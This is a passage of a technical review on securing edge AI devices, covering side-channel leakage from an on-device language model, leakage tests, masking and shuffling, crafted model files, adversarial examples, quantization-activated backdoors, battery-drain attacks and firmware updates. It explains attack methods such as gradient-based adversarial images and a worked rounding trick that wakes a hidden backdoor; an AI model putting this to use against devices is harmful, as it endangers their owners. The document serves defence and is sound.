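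People's data may be easier to steal than model weights. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues held a probe against the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5 running a small language model. They collected 120,750 traces as the model produced 50 words such as "cancer" and "depression", and trained an image classifier on pictures of the signals. The classifier then identified 97.2% of the words in new recordings, each from a single trace. An eavesdropper on a language model has to work from single traces because the secret changes with every word.

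Results were much weaker when the model produced a word missing from the training set. The correct word was among the 100 likeliest of about 128,000 in 67% of cases, but almost never among the top five. These guesses could still reveal that a conversation is about illness.

Alhalawani and colleagues also reconstructed prompts and found the right keyword in 88.7% of them. But every prompt in that test asked the model to say "hello" and one of the 50 words, so the keyword was also the next word the model produced. The test is therefore poor evidence that an attacker could reconstruct a patient's question to a medical assistant. The researchers also used a signal to find the right part of each trace, drew the training and test traces from the same collection, and fixed the processor's speed, which on a real device changes with workload and temperature.

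In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the software on the target. The microcontroller experiments come closest to attacking a fielded product, because small processors do one thing at a time and attacking them takes few traces. Someone with a stolen doorbell would still have to learn the model's structure, supply known images and find the start of each inference. Anyone who can supply 50,000 images could instead train an imitation model on the doorbell's outputs, as in *Breaking TinyML*, without a probe. Power measurements are worth the extra work mainly if the thief needs the exact weights or a decryption key.

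### The standard leakage test

Trying every possible attack on a chip would take too long, so laboratories often check first whether its measurements depend on the data at all. They record one set of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, then calculate Welch's t-statistic at each moment:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*N*₁ + *s*₂²/*N*₂).

Here *m* is the average measurement in each set, *s*² its variance and *N* the number of traces. Testers usually take a *t* above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a sign of leakage. They can also keep the input fixed and compare a fixed weight with random ones, which is closer to what a model's owner wants to know.

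Suppose the averages differ by 0.3 units, both variances are 9, and each set has 10,000 traces. Then *t* = 0.3/√0.0018 ≈ 7.1, and the device fails. A defence that adds random variation might quadruple the variances to 36 and leave the averages unchanged. This halves *t* to about 3.5, so the device passes. But the leak remains, and recording 16,200 traces per set would be enough to fail the device again. With 40,000 per set, *t* would return to 7.1.

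A pass is therefore meaningful only for the number of traces, probe position and fixed input that the tester used. Even with unlimited traces, the test can miss a leak because it compares only averages. Suppose a chip hides a secret bit by storing a pair of bits, chosen at random each time from 00 and 11 if the secret is 0, or from 01 and 10 if it is 1. The number of ones averages one in both cases, but the power varies when the secret is 0 and stays constant when it is 1. An attacker can measure that variation, so a careful tester should also compare variances.

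Failing the test also does not prove that anyone can steal the weights. The first layer handles the input directly, so its power use differs between fixed and random inputs even if the weights are well hidden.

Long traces can also produce false alarms. Without any leakage, *t* crosses the threshold at about seven points in a million. Alhalawani and colleagues treated a single crossing as evidence of leakage, but their traces had about 11 million points, so roughly 76 would cross by chance. Their success in identifying words is much better evidence that the device leaks.

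### What the defences cost

Masking is the usual defence for encryption keys. To mask a model, the device splits each weight *w* into two random-looking parts, *a* and *b*, that add up to *w*, and chooses new parts for every inference. It calculates *ax* and *bx* separately and adds them only when that is safe, so no single step uses *w* itself. This roughly doubles the number of multiplications. ReLU, the common function that replaces negative results with zero, is harder to mask because neither part shows whether the sum is negative. Narkthong and colleagues cite a masked neural-network circuit that took only 3.5% longer but needed 5.9 times the area on an FPGA, so its area multiplied by time was about six times as large. As the two-bit example shows, a value split into two parts is still open to an attacker who combines measurements.

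Shuffling adds less overhead. The device performs a layer's multiplications in a new random order each time, so the attacker doesn't know which weight is being used at a given moment. With 100 multiplications, the target weight is in the expected position only 1% of the time. This cuts the correlation to a hundredth, and because the number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, the attacker needs 10,000 times as many. But the attacker can reduce that factor to about 100 by adding up the power over all 100 positions. A weight that needed 300 traces without shuffling would then need about 30,000.

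The routine that chooses the order may also leak information. Fillo and colleagues cite a version of the standard Fisher–Yates shuffling routine that its designers hardened against power measurements for use with neural networks.

Inserting useless instructions at random also disturbs the timing. Ibex has this option, which slowed Narkthong and colleagues' test calculation by 37% and raised the number of traces their attack needed per weight from hundreds to between 10,000 and 37,000. They overcame this defense by keeping only traces of similar length, in which the useful instructions were more likely to line up. At ten traces per second, recording 37,000 takes about an hour, plus the time for the traces that the attacker discards. Their own design, ShuffleV, mainly reorders the program's real instructions inside the processor. It slowed the calculation by 13.7% and needed no change to the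 program, but it requires a different processor.

A developer can also rescale and reorder neurons without changing the model's answers. Take two layers that calculate

*y* = *W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂.

For any positive number *c*, ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*). The developer can therefore multiply all the weights entering a neuron, and its bias, by *c* and divide the weights leaving it by *c*. If *D* is a diagonal matrix of such factors and *P* a matrix that reorders the neurons, the new layers are

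*W*₁′ = *PDW*₁, *b*₁′ = *PDb*₁ and *W*₂′ = *W*₂*D*⁻¹*P*⁻¹.

Rescaling and reordering the weights once before sale does not protect against theft, because an attacker who recovers the new weights has a model that works just as well. The device would have to draw new scaling factors and a new order for every inference, then read and rewrite its weights, and those steps can leak too. Rescaling also leaves the ratios between the weights entering a neuron unchanged, and it fails for activation functions that curve or have an upper limit, such as the sigmoid and ReLU6.

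Number formats also limit rescaling. In floating point, multiplying by 2 or 4 is exact but changes only the exponent, which leaves the other bits exposed. This is why lookalikes scored so well in Fillo and colleagues' attack. In a quantized model where each neuron has its own step size *s*, rescaling may not change the stored weights, because round(*cw*/*cs*) = round(*w*/*s*). If the step stays fixed, the new weights may need rounding or no longer fit in 8 bits. For most TinyML models, rescaling is therefore a weak defence, and reordering neurons amounts to shuffling.

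### Several versions of each layer

In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) sought a defence that works on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator whose circuits and instructions buyers cannot change. They train several versions of each layer and pick one per layer at random for each inference. They also pick versions at random during training, so that the versions work together in any combination, and they reward differences between the versions. With *V* versions of each of *L* layers, the model has *V^L* combinations, so eight versions of each of two layers give 64.

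The chip cannot follow an instruction such as "if the number is 2, use version B". The program therefore multiplies the chosen version by 1 and the others by 0, then adds the results. For convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, the chip has to calculate the output of every version and throw away all but one. This explains much of the cost:

| Protected model | Inference time | Model size | Change in accuracy |
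|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2 versions of both layers | 3.4 times | 2.3 times | +0.6 points |
| Small photographs, 2 versions of every layer | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | −0.5 points |
| EfficientNet, 3 versions of the first two layers | 3.2 times | 1.04 times | −0.3 points |

On the digit model, the highest *t* in the second layer fell from 312 to 101. A tester would need about 9.5 times as many traces to reach the original score. In the first layer, it fell only from 155 to 152. Kurian and colleagues attribute this small drop to leakage from the input. The first layer of EfficientNet improved more, by 71%.

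The number of combinations exaggerates the protection because an attacker works on one layer at a time and faces only *V* versions of it. Kurian and colleagues' own formula also shows diminishing returns. It predicts that *t* is at most

*t*₁ / √(1 + *k* × *d*² × (*V* − 1)/*V*),

where *t*₁ is the unprotected score, *d* the smallest distance between two versions and *k* a constant for the chip and model. The last factor is already 1/2 for two versions and never exceeds 1. At the same distance, any number of extra versions can therefore reduce *t* by a further 29% at most. In the experiments, the versions also moved closer together as their number grew.

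With eight versions trained to differ much more, *t* fell below 4.5 in most of the second layer, though its peak stayed slightly above. In the first layer, *t* still reached 42. This test used only 20,000 traces, but the earlier ones used 100,000. Since *t* grows with the square root of the number of traces, any point above 2.0 in this test would probably have exceeded 4.5 with 100,000.

### Protecting a finished chip

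Few companies that make doorbells or sensors design their own processors. What they can do depends mainly on how much of the inference code they control:

| Defence | On a microcontroller with open inference code | On a fixed accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Possible in software, but slow and easy to get wrong | No |
| Shuffling multiplications | Yes | No |
| Reordering instructions in the processor | No | No |
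| Rescaling neurons | For some floating-point models, with little benefit | Little benefit |
| Several versions of each layer | Yes, if storage allows | Yes, as on the Edge TPU |
| Metal shielding | Yes | Yes |

Shuffling is the most reasonable defense to try first on a microcontroller, because the developer can add it to the inference code without retraining the model. Using multiple layer versions may add less inference time on a microcontroller than on the Edge TPU, since a microcontroller can load only the chosen version. It still has to store them all, and two versions of a 400 KB model take up 800 KB, most of the storage on a 1 MB chip. If a battery-powered device has to calculate every version, the extra inference time also shortens its battery life.

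Shielding weakens the radio signal outside the case. *Kraken* recommends it against measurements from a distance, but an attacker who owns the device can open the case. Designers can also omit any status light or pin that marks the start of each inference. This adds no overhead, though a patient attacker can often find the start from the pattern in the signal.

Limiting the number of inferences helps most when an attack needs many traces. At one inference per second, collecting the 20 million traces in *BarraCUDA* would take 231 days, while collecting the 171 in *Guess My Weight* would take about three minutes. A rate limit therefore does little for a small, unprotected microcontroller unless the developer also makes each trace less informative.

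If the device encrypts its model, protecting the key should come first. Some chips have an encryption circuit that the manufacturer has hardened against power measurements, and using it requires far less work than masking a neural network. A buyer should ask the manufacturer how many traces it recorded, where it measured and which operation it tested. A good result for the encryption circuit doesn't show whether the multiplications that later use the decrypted weights leak information.

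## Handling hostile inputs, faulty model files and battery drain

Encryption and shielding protect information already on the device. The device must also handle inputs from outside, including model files, camera images and events that wake it up. An attacker who crafts these inputs carefully may be able to do harm without stealing anything.

### How a model file can corrupt memory

The inference runtime has bugs like any other software. One common runtime is LiteRT, which Google recently renamed from TensorFlow Lite. Its model files list the operations to run, the weights, and the shape of each tensor (an array of numbers). TensorFlow Lite Micro, the version for microcontrollers, runs the listed operations with an interpreter, a design David, Duke and colleagues chose for its flexibility (*TensorFlow Lite Micro*, 2020). *Quantization and Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Microcontrollers*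 (2021) compares the model's structure to microcode, low-level instructions that the runtime interprets as it runs.

A model file is therefore more like a program than an image file. TensorFlow's security policy equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code and recommends a sandbox, which limits what a program can access. TensorFlow's microcontroller project refers readers to the same policy, but most microcontrollers have nothing like a sandbox.

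Tensor shapes are a frequent source of trouble because the runtime multiplies a tensor's dimensions to calculate how much memory it needs. A tensor of 65,536 by 65,537 one-byte numbers needs 4,295,032,832 bytes, but a 32-bit counter wraps to zero at 4,294,967,296, so it holds only 65,536. Software that allocates memory from this number reserves 64 KB and may then read or write far beyond it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42627* (2026) describes such an overflow in Arm NN, a runtime for larger Arm processors, where a crafted file passes the size check and makes the software read beyond its buffer.

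TensorFlow Lite Micro itself rejects a model whose peak memory use exceeds the block that the developer set aside. *TinySeg* (2024) explains that the framework works out when the model needs each intermediate tensor and lets tensors share memory if they are never needed at the same time. The check catches accidental mistakes, such as an oversized model, but any check of this kind depends on correct sizes.

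On a phone, the operating system normally confines a stray write to one app. On a microcontroller without a configured memory protection unit, the write may change the radio code's data or the alarm threshold, or let the attacker run code with full privileges. A stray read may not cause a crash, because the runtime can treat whatever comes next in memory as weights and keep running, giving wrong answers.

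### Which flaws reach small devices

Public advisories for LiteRT list the affected TensorFlow releases but generally don't specify whether the microcontroller version shares the faulty code. Developers must work this out from its design. OSV's *CVE-2022-23561* (2022), for example, describes a crafted model that overwrites the list LiteRT uses to track free memory, a flaw NIST classifies as an out-of-bounds write. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists an operator that reads outside a tensor's shape when the file gives an invalid axis number. Corgea's *ExecuTorch vulnerable to Heap-based Buffer Overflow* concerns PyTorch's runtime for phones and small devices, which can crash or run an attacker's code while loading a model.

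| Flaw | Severity | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| LiteRT: overwritten memory list | 8.8 | Phones and Linux devices. TensorFlow Lite Micro needs no dynamic memory allocation, so this route probably does not exist there |
| LiteRT: invalid axis number | Not given | Also microcontrollers, if their version of the operator lacks the check |
| Arm NN: overflowing dimensions | 6.2 | Phones and Linux devices |
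| ExecuTorch: overflows during loading | 9.8 | Possibly microcontrollers too, if they use the same loading code |

The last column is inferred from how the runtimes work, so a developer should confirm it in the source code. This check is manageable because microcontroller firmware usually includes only the operators its model needs, and advisories about operators left out of the firmware do not apply.

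An advisory's number can make an old flaw look new. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-936*, on a buffer overflow in one operator, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3146* (2026), on an integer overflow in another, both describe flaws from 2022. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3151* (2026) covers another old overflow, in the function that creates LiteRT's arrays of integers. A team that searches only for recent flaws is probably safe from these if its runtime is recent, but a chipmaker's development kit may contain a copy several years old. Exposure depends on the version of the runtime in the finished firmware.

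An attacker must get a bad file onto the device to exploit any of these flaws. If the device accepts only signed models, the attacker needs the signing key or must persuade the manufacturer to sign the file. A manufacturer could plausibly sign a bad file if it downloads a ready-made model from a public collection and ships it unchanged.

### Four ways to handle model files

| Approach | Cost | Remaining gap |
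|---|---|---|
| Test the file before release | Nothing on the device | A file that someone substitutes later |
| Check the file on the device | Code and time at each load | A bad file that the manufacturer signed |
| Use a memory-safe language | A smaller choice of software | An error can still stop the device |
| Compile the model into fixed code | New firmware for every new model | Bugs in the code generator |

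Before release, a developer can load the exact model file on a PC, using the same runtime version as the device and a tool that stops the program at the first access outside an array. The developer should run the same test on deliberately damaged copies of the file to see whether the runtime rejects them.

The device has to check a model file before the runtime reads it, because the code that reads the file may contain the flaw. Thistle's *TensorFlow Lite / LiteRT*, documentation for a commercial tool, describes verifying the model before creating the interpreter. Its examples are Raspberry Pi computers, Coral accelerators and phones. After verifying the signature, firmware can compare the number of tensors and their dimensions with fixed limits. For example, if a product's camera always delivers 96 × 96 pixels, the firmware can reject a larger input.

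*MicroFlow* (2024) presents an inference engine for small devices. The engine is written in Rust, a language designed to prevent most stray memory reads and writes. This protection does not cover C or assembly routines that a developer adds for speed. Even if the program stops safely on a bad file, a doorbell that depends on it will stop working.

Compiling the model removes the model file. The shapes become constants in the firmware, which the ordinary secure-boot signature covers. *EdgeMark* (2025) describes earlier work in which running a model directly, without the interpreter, used less memory and shortened set-up but left inference time unchanged. The interpreter takes under 2 KB in its barest form, so security is often a better reason to remove it than saving space. Compiling seems the best choice for a product whose model changes only with its firmware, while other products should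 combine signatures, limits and testing.

### How to make a picture that fools a model

A perfectly valid input can also be hostile. An adversarial example often differs from an ordinary input only by changes too small for a person to notice. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, is

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* sign(∇*L*).

Here *x* is the picture and *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient ∇*L* shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value makes the answer worse, and the attacker changes every value by *ε* in that direction. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, repeats this in small steps while keeping each value within *ε* of the original. A common limit is 8 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255.

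Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 96 × 96 pixels contains 27,648 numbers. If changing each number raises the wrong answer's score by only 0.0001, the changes together raise it by about 2.8, which can easily be enough to change the model's answer.

### Whether rounding protects a model

Since at least 2019, when *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* appeared, researchers have asked whether quantization makes models harder to fool. Costa and Pinto (2024) tested this most thoroughly in *David and Goliath*, using three small image models, ten attacks and six defences.

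Their results show that a direct attack can miss a weakness in an 8-bit model. One attack adds random coloured squares to a picture and keeps those that make the model less certain. It cut the accuracy of a 32-bit model that sorts pictures into ten categories from 88.3% to 6.1%, but the 8-bit version still reached 82.3%. When the researchers gave the 8-bit version altered pictures made on the 32-bit model, its accuracy fell to 29.9%.

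Rounding creates flat steps, which had hidden the weakness. When Costa and Pinto estimated gradients by making small changes, 88% of the values were zero for the 8-bit model, compared with 70% for the 32-bit one. A developer who tests only with attacks that estimate gradients this way may therefore mistake flat steps for robustness.

Whether pictures made on a PC work on the device depends on the attack. These five all used the 32-bit model to make the pictures. The second column divides the reported total change by the number of values changed, so it is only a rough average:

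| Attack | Average change, in brightness levels | 32-bit accuracy | 8-bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, keeping the total change small | 0.2 | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.3 | 6.6% | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 0.8 | 7.1% | 9.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, keeping the largest change small | 1.1 | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| GeoDA | 3.9 | 11.0% | 66.2% |

Converting a picture to 8-bit removes most changes of a quarter of a level, but changes of about one level often survive. Large changes can also fail. GeoDA's are fitted to the 32-bit model's exact boundary between two answers, and quantization moves that boundary. An attacker who has the original model or a good imitation can pick a method that transfers well, so rounding is no defence against them.

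### Results on real boards

*Breaking TinyML* tested attacks that used only an imitation of the target model. Huckelberry and colleagues used the imitation to alter 1,000 test pictures by up to 8 levels per pixel value, then fed them to the 8-bit models through the sensor connection. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0% on the ten-category model and from 86.1% to 73.4% on the person detector. The researchers suggest that the person detector held up better because a model with only two answers has a simpler decision boundary, so a picture must change more to cross it.

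Even the smaller drop in accuracy is hard to interpret for a doorbell, because accuracy combines missed people with false alarms, and a burglar cares only about going undetected.

Querying the ten-category model to build the imitation would take 0.5, 1.8 or 3.4 hours, depending on the board. The random-squares attack would take 9 to 136 hours and has to start again for each new picture. It also needs the model's scores, which most small devices do not reveal.

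The attack by Huckelberry and colleagues cut the 8-bit model's accuracy by 47.3 percentage points and the 32-bit version's by 44.6, which makes it doubtful that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware, as they say it does. Rival attacks that rely on the model's scores, by contrast, do much worse against 8-bit models than against 32-bit ones. Two rivals that use only the model's answers cut the 8-bit version's accuracy on the ten-category task by 81.0 and 74.5 points, about as much as the 32-bit version's. However, they need thousands of queries for each picture, and they failed completely against the person detector in both formats.

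### Objects and signals

These experiments altered pixel values in digital images, which required the attacker to connect a circuit in place of the camera. Anyone who can do that to a doorbell could also send it an unaltered picture of an empty porch. Digital tests are useful for comparing models, but they provide little evidence of what someone could achieve from the pavement without tampering with the device.

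A physical object has to fool the model through the camera's lens, from several distances and angles, and in changing light. The sensor's noise would probably hide changes of a few brightness levels. Attackers therefore use conspicuous patterns on a small area, such as a sticker or a printed shirt, where they can change the colours as much as they like. Huckelberry and colleagues warn of a sticker against parking-fee detectors, which would be of this kind, but they did not make or test one. A pattern that works on one device may also fool others with the same model.

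An attacker can also aim a signal at the sensor without placing anything in the scene. Researchers have used sound to shake the moving part of an accelerometer, and laser light to make a microphone register speech that nobody spoke. An attacker can blind a camera with a bright lamp without knowing anything about the model. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, add that false readings in a factory may mislead software that predicts when machines need maintenance. A small shaker fixed to a pump's housing may be easier to build than an adversarial example against its vibration sensor.

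Retraining the model gives little protection against signals that make a sensor produce false readings. A better defence is a second sensor that the same signal does not affect. A pump monitor could compare vibration with the motor's current, and a doorbell could compare its camera image with a heat sensor's reading. The extra sensor costs money and uses power, and the two readings will sometimes conflict when there is no attack. Cheaper measures include a cover that keeps light off the microphone and a check for readings that are impossible or perfectly constant.

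### Defences that fit in kilobytes

Adversarial training is the most practical defence for a microcontroller. The developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to answer them correctly. The finished model has the same size and speed, so the device needs no extra memory. The cost appears in accuracy on ordinary pictures, which Costa and Pinto measured for 8-bit models:

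| Task | Ordinary accuracy without the defence | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten categories of picture | 87.5% | 81.8% |
| Person detection | 91.0% | 78.5% |
| Coffee plant diseases | 97.0% | 96.0% |

On the ten-category task, the trained model's accuracy against AutoAttack was 73.2%, up from 9.8%. The gain was much smaller against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, where accuracy rose from 5.6% to 18.0%.

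The defence seems to reduce accuracy too much to be worthwhile for person detection. It lowers accuracy by 12.5 percentage points even when there is no attack, about the same as the 12.7 points that an undefended detector lost to the attack in *Breaking TinyML*. A doorbell maker who expects few such attacks would lose more accuracy overall with the defence than without it. The coffee model loses only one point, so it makes sense to measure the loss for each product before deciding.

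Other defences clean the input. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours in a picture and smooths it, then compares the model's outputs for the original and cleaned versions. A second copy of a 96 × 96 colour picture takes 27 KB, which many chips have room for, but the second inference doubles the time and energy. Pixel Defend is not realistic for a microcontroller because it rebuilds the picture with another neural network, which is so large that Costa and Pinto could test it only on 32 × 32 pixel pictures.

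Both methods removed small changes well and large ones badly. These results may overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers tested them on pictures made to fool the undefended model. An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can account for it when making the pictures.

*AdvScan* (2026) proposes detecting adversarial examples from the device's power use while the model runs. A product would need a circuit to measure the power and a way to analyse the measurements, which is a lot to add to a cheap sensor. Requiring the same answer in several frames adds much less to the device and filters out brief attacks, though a sticker that fools the model in one frame may well fool it in the next.

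### Backdoors that appear after compression

A model with a backdoor works normally except when its input contains a trigger, such as a small yellow square, which makes it produce the output its attacker chose. The attacker can plant the backdoor by tampering with the training data or by publishing a ready-made model for others to use. In their 2024 survey, Huckelberry and colleagues report that backdoors work on lightweight networks, and they call for screening before deployment.

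Quantization does not reliably remove a backdoor, and it can even activate one. Suppose the trigger activates 200 inputs to a neuron, 100 with a weight of 0.0041 and 100 with a weight of −0.0039. In the 32-bit model, they add up to 0.41 − 0.39 = 0.02, which has almost no effect. With a quantization step size of 0.008, 0.0041 rounds to 0.008 and −0.0039 rounds to 0. The sum becomes 0.8, which is 40 times as large and enough to make the backdoor work.

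Someone who inspects only the 32-bit model would find nothing, so the developer has to test the file that goes on the device, after all compression and with the runtime the device uses. A good score on ordinary pictures is not enough, since they do not contain the trigger. The developer should also look for inputs on which the 32-bit and 8-bit versions strongly disagree, and try small patches in many positions and colours.

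Rounding the model differently may also help. With a step size of 0.010, all 200 weights in the example would round to zero. A careful attacker might prepare for several step sizes, so the new version needs testing too. Huckelberry and colleagues consider it an open question how well backdoors tied to one compression method carry over to others. Retraining a downloaded model on trusted data is a sensible extra precaution, but it is not guaranteed to remove the backdoor.

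Some devices keep learning after installation, which Somvanshi and colleagues describe as a way to adapt to new conditions, though Costa and Pinto consider training on such small chips to be at a very early stage. This learning gives attackers another way to corrupt the model. A pump sensor that continually relearns its baseline for normal vibration could come to treat a failing bearing as normal if the readings change slowly enough. Sen and Dasgupta warn that if many devices send their learned changes to a server, a malicious device can poison the shared model, and the server cannot see the data behind each change. Learned weights also no longer match the manufacturer's signed hash. A cautious design keeps the signed original, limits how far the learned part can move from it, and restores it if accuracy on a few stored examples falls.

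### Inputs that drain the battery

An attacker who cannot fool the model may still exhaust it. A 3 watt-hour battery holds 10,800 joules. If a device runs one inference a minute and each takes 10 millijoules, the battery could supply 1,080,000 inferences, enough for 750 days. If somebody forces an inference every second and each takes 30 millijoules, the battery lasts about 4 days. (The radio and sleep current would shorten the 750 days considerably.)

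Of this 180-fold increase, a factor of 60 comes from running the model more often and only a factor of 3 from using more energy per run. Waking the device is also easier than increasing the energy each run uses, because an attacker can tie a ribbon in front of a motion sensor without knowing anything about the model.

Research on battery drain has concentrated on sponge attacks, which use inputs or training data that make each inference take more energy. These attacks work best on hardware that saves energy by skipping calculations with zeros, because the attacker can reduce the number of zeros. Most microcontrollers carry out the same multiplications for every image, so a specially made image should make little difference to energy use. The risk is greater if a small model decides when to start a large one, since an attacker can then try to keep the large one running.

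Spiking neural networks, whose units send signals only when their accumulated input reaches a threshold, are more exposed to battery-drain attacks. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) tested a single pattern that raises the energy needed to process any input. On a gesture-recognition task, the pattern added 808 microjoules per inference, or about 70 joules a day at one inference a second. That alone would empty the 3 watt-hour battery in five months. The paper estimated the added energy for Intel's Loihi chip by counting operations and multiplying by 23.6 picojoules each; it did not measure the chip's power.

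An attacker who can influence training can make a model waste energy even on ordinary inputs. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) tested this attack on mobile devices, after earlier experiments had used desktop hardware and a simulated chip. Its results suggest that more advanced accelerators may be more vulnerable, perhaps because they gain more from skipping zeros. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) applied such an attack to models that recognise activities such as walking from motion sensors. The models used more energy and answered more slowly without losing accuracy, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The paper proposes pruning, the removal of less important weights, as a defence. Developers can also measure the finished model's energy use on the real board and compare it with that of a clean model of the same design.

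### Limits and what they miss

A limit on how often the model runs works against every attack that depends on waking it, but it also makes the device miss things. If inferences are *T* seconds apart and a visitor stays for a shorter time *d*, the chance of missing them is 1 − *d*/*T*. For a visitor who stays ten seconds, with 30 millijoules per inference and an attacker who triggers the device constantly, the choice looks like this:

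| Shortest gap between inferences | Battery life under attack | Chance of missing the visitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 days | 0% |
| 10 seconds | 42 days | 0% |
| 30 seconds | 125 days | 67% |
| 60 seconds | 250 days | 83% |
| 120 seconds | 500 days | 92% |

A gap of ten seconds is an easy choice here because it makes the battery last ten times as long and catches everyone who stays at least ten seconds. Longer gaps extend battery life further but miss more visitors.

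A daily energy budget protects the battery, but it needs more care because an attacker can use it up to disable detection. With 20 joules a day, the doorbell could run 666 inferences at 30 millijoules each. An attacker who triggered one every second would exhaust the budget in about 11 minutes, and the doorbell would detect nothing for the rest of the day.

Letting the allowance build up gradually is better. The doorbell might save up to 30 unused inferences and gain a new one every two minutes. It could then examine an ordinary visitor once a second, yet a constant attack would use at most about 22 joules a day, plus 0.9 joules for the saved inferences. During an attack it would still miss most short visits, so it should report that the allowance has run out and fall back on something that uses less energy, such as ringing whenever the motion sensor detects movement. The count has to persist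 through a restart, or an attacker who can reset the device gets a fresh allowance each time.

A heart monitor should not skip measurements to save its battery. It can refuse optional requests first, such as those from a phone app, and keep a reserve that only the alarm can use. If the drain continues, the monitor should warn the patient while there is still time to charge it.

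## Delivering updates to devices with little memory, power or bandwidth

Many of the flaws described so far stay on a device until someone updates its software. The update process must also be secure, because an attacker who controls it can run code on every device. For this reason, *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021) describes an update as authorised remote code execution. The document, also known as RFC 9019, was produced by the SUIT working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols.

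### From the build to the first restart

For a doorbell that detects people, an update goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer compiles the firmware and packs it with the model into one file, the image.
2. A tool writes the update manifest, which describes what the update contains, which devices it is for and how to install it. The manifest includes the image's hash.
3. The manufacturer signs the manifest. Because of the hash, this one signature also covers the image.
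4. The doorbell receives the manifest, checks its signature and whether it applies to this product, and only then fetches the image.
5. It hashes the image and compares the result with the manifest.
6. It installs the image and restarts. The bootloader checks the image again, because someone may have replaced it since the download.
7. The new firmware tests itself and reports its version to the server.
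8. If the test fails, the bootloader returns to the old version or fetches another one.

Each step can fail in its own way, and the operator has to work out the cause from a distance:

| Step | Typical failure | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Build | A bug that affects one hardware revision | Some units restart repeatedly, the rest look fine |
| Describe | Wrong product identifier in the manifest | The intended devices refuse the update |
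| Sign | Wrong key | Every device refuses with the same error |
| Transmit | Weak signal, or a device that is asleep | Some devices stay "pending" for weeks |
| Verify | Damaged or altered image | Scattered refusals, each after a full download |
| Install | Power cut while writing | The device disappears or returns with the old version |
| Confirm | New firmware cannot reach the server | Silence, then a report from the old version |
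| Fall back | No working version left | The device never returns |

In one of Moran's message sequences, the device reports that the update is complete, restarts, and reports again once the new firmware is running. Only the second report shows that the update worked, so an operator who counts the first as success will miss devices that stopped responding between the two.

A self-test that only checks the connection to the server would accept a model that gives wrong answers. The firmware can also carry one or two sample inputs and compare the model's scores on them with the expected ones. A sample greyscale picture of 96 × 96 pixels takes 9 KB. Devices also need a limit on update attempts, because one that downloads and rejects the same bad update every night may soon drain its battery.

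### What the manifest contains

Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz's *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, also known as RFC 9124, lists the information a manifest needs and the threat behind each item. These are the most important for a small device:

| Item | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Sequence number that only rises | Installing an old version with known flaws |
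| Vendor and class identifiers | Installing firmware meant for another product |
| Hash of the image | Installing an altered or damaged image |
| Size of the image | A download that never ends and fills the storage |
| Storage location | Overwriting the wrong part of the flash |
| Hash of the installed version | Applying a difference file to the wrong base |

A class is a set of devices that can all run the same firmware. Each class needs its own identifier because manufacturers often keep a product's name when they change its hardware. The identifier can also reflect the version of a runtime library. This is useful for machine learning because a model may need an operation that an older inference runtime lacks.

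*A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines how to encode all this compactly. In June 2026, the format was still a draft after 37 revisions. By January 2026, the IESG, which approves IETF standards, had asked for final comments on a related document about managing updates. Manufacturers can use the format now, but they should record which revision each bootloader understands, because they can rarely replace a bootloader safely in the field.

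A manifest in this format works like a short script. Its commands check conditions, such as the device's class, or perform actions, such as copying or unpacking data. This makes the format flexible, but a bug in the code that reads the script could expose the whole device. Moran therefore recommends keeping that code small.

The manifest format also saves bandwidth and energy. A server can remove the human-readable text from a manifest without invalidating the signature, because the signed part contains only the text's hash. If a sensor restarts whenever it wakes up, its bootloader can check the signature once and add its own authentication code, which takes much less energy to verify at each restart. This is safe only if other software cannot read the bootloader's key.

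### Rollback protection

A signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the signed firmware, so an attacker can resend an old update. The device therefore stores the highest sequence number it has accepted and refuses any update with a lower one.

Rollback protection can stop a device from returning to its previous version when an update fails. If the device raises its stored minimum version number as soon as it installs version 8, and version 8 crashes, it may be unable to return to version 7. It should raise the number only after version 8 has passed its self-test. However, an attacker who can make the test fail, for example by jamming the radio, can keep the device on version 7.

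Moran and colleagues' draft requires the device to pick the latest valid version, but lets the manufacturer decide whether it may try the next latest if that one fails. A reasonable policy is to let the device fall back one version after an ordinary release, but not after a release that fixes a serious flaw. If such a release fails, the bootloader needs another way to recover, such as downloading a corrected version. If an operator wants to reinstall old code, the manufacturer can sign it again with a higher version number.

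The stored number also needs protection. A device can keep it in one-time fuses, which are hard to reset, but a counter with 64 fuses allows only 64 increases. A manufacturer that used one fuse for each monthly release would run out in a little over five years, so it should use one only when a release fixes a security flaw.

Sequence numbers do not fully protect a device that has been offline. If a sensor with version 3 spends a year in a warehouse while the manufacturer reaches version 9, an attacker can offer it version 6, which has a known flaw, and the sensor will accept it because 6 is higher than 3. Moran and colleagues suggest an expiry date in the manifest, but this requires a clock that the attacker cannot change. A sensor without one can request the current version number from a trusted server before it accepts any update. The last update for a discontinued product should have no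 expiry date, since nothing will replace it.

### Why the model and firmware need a joint check

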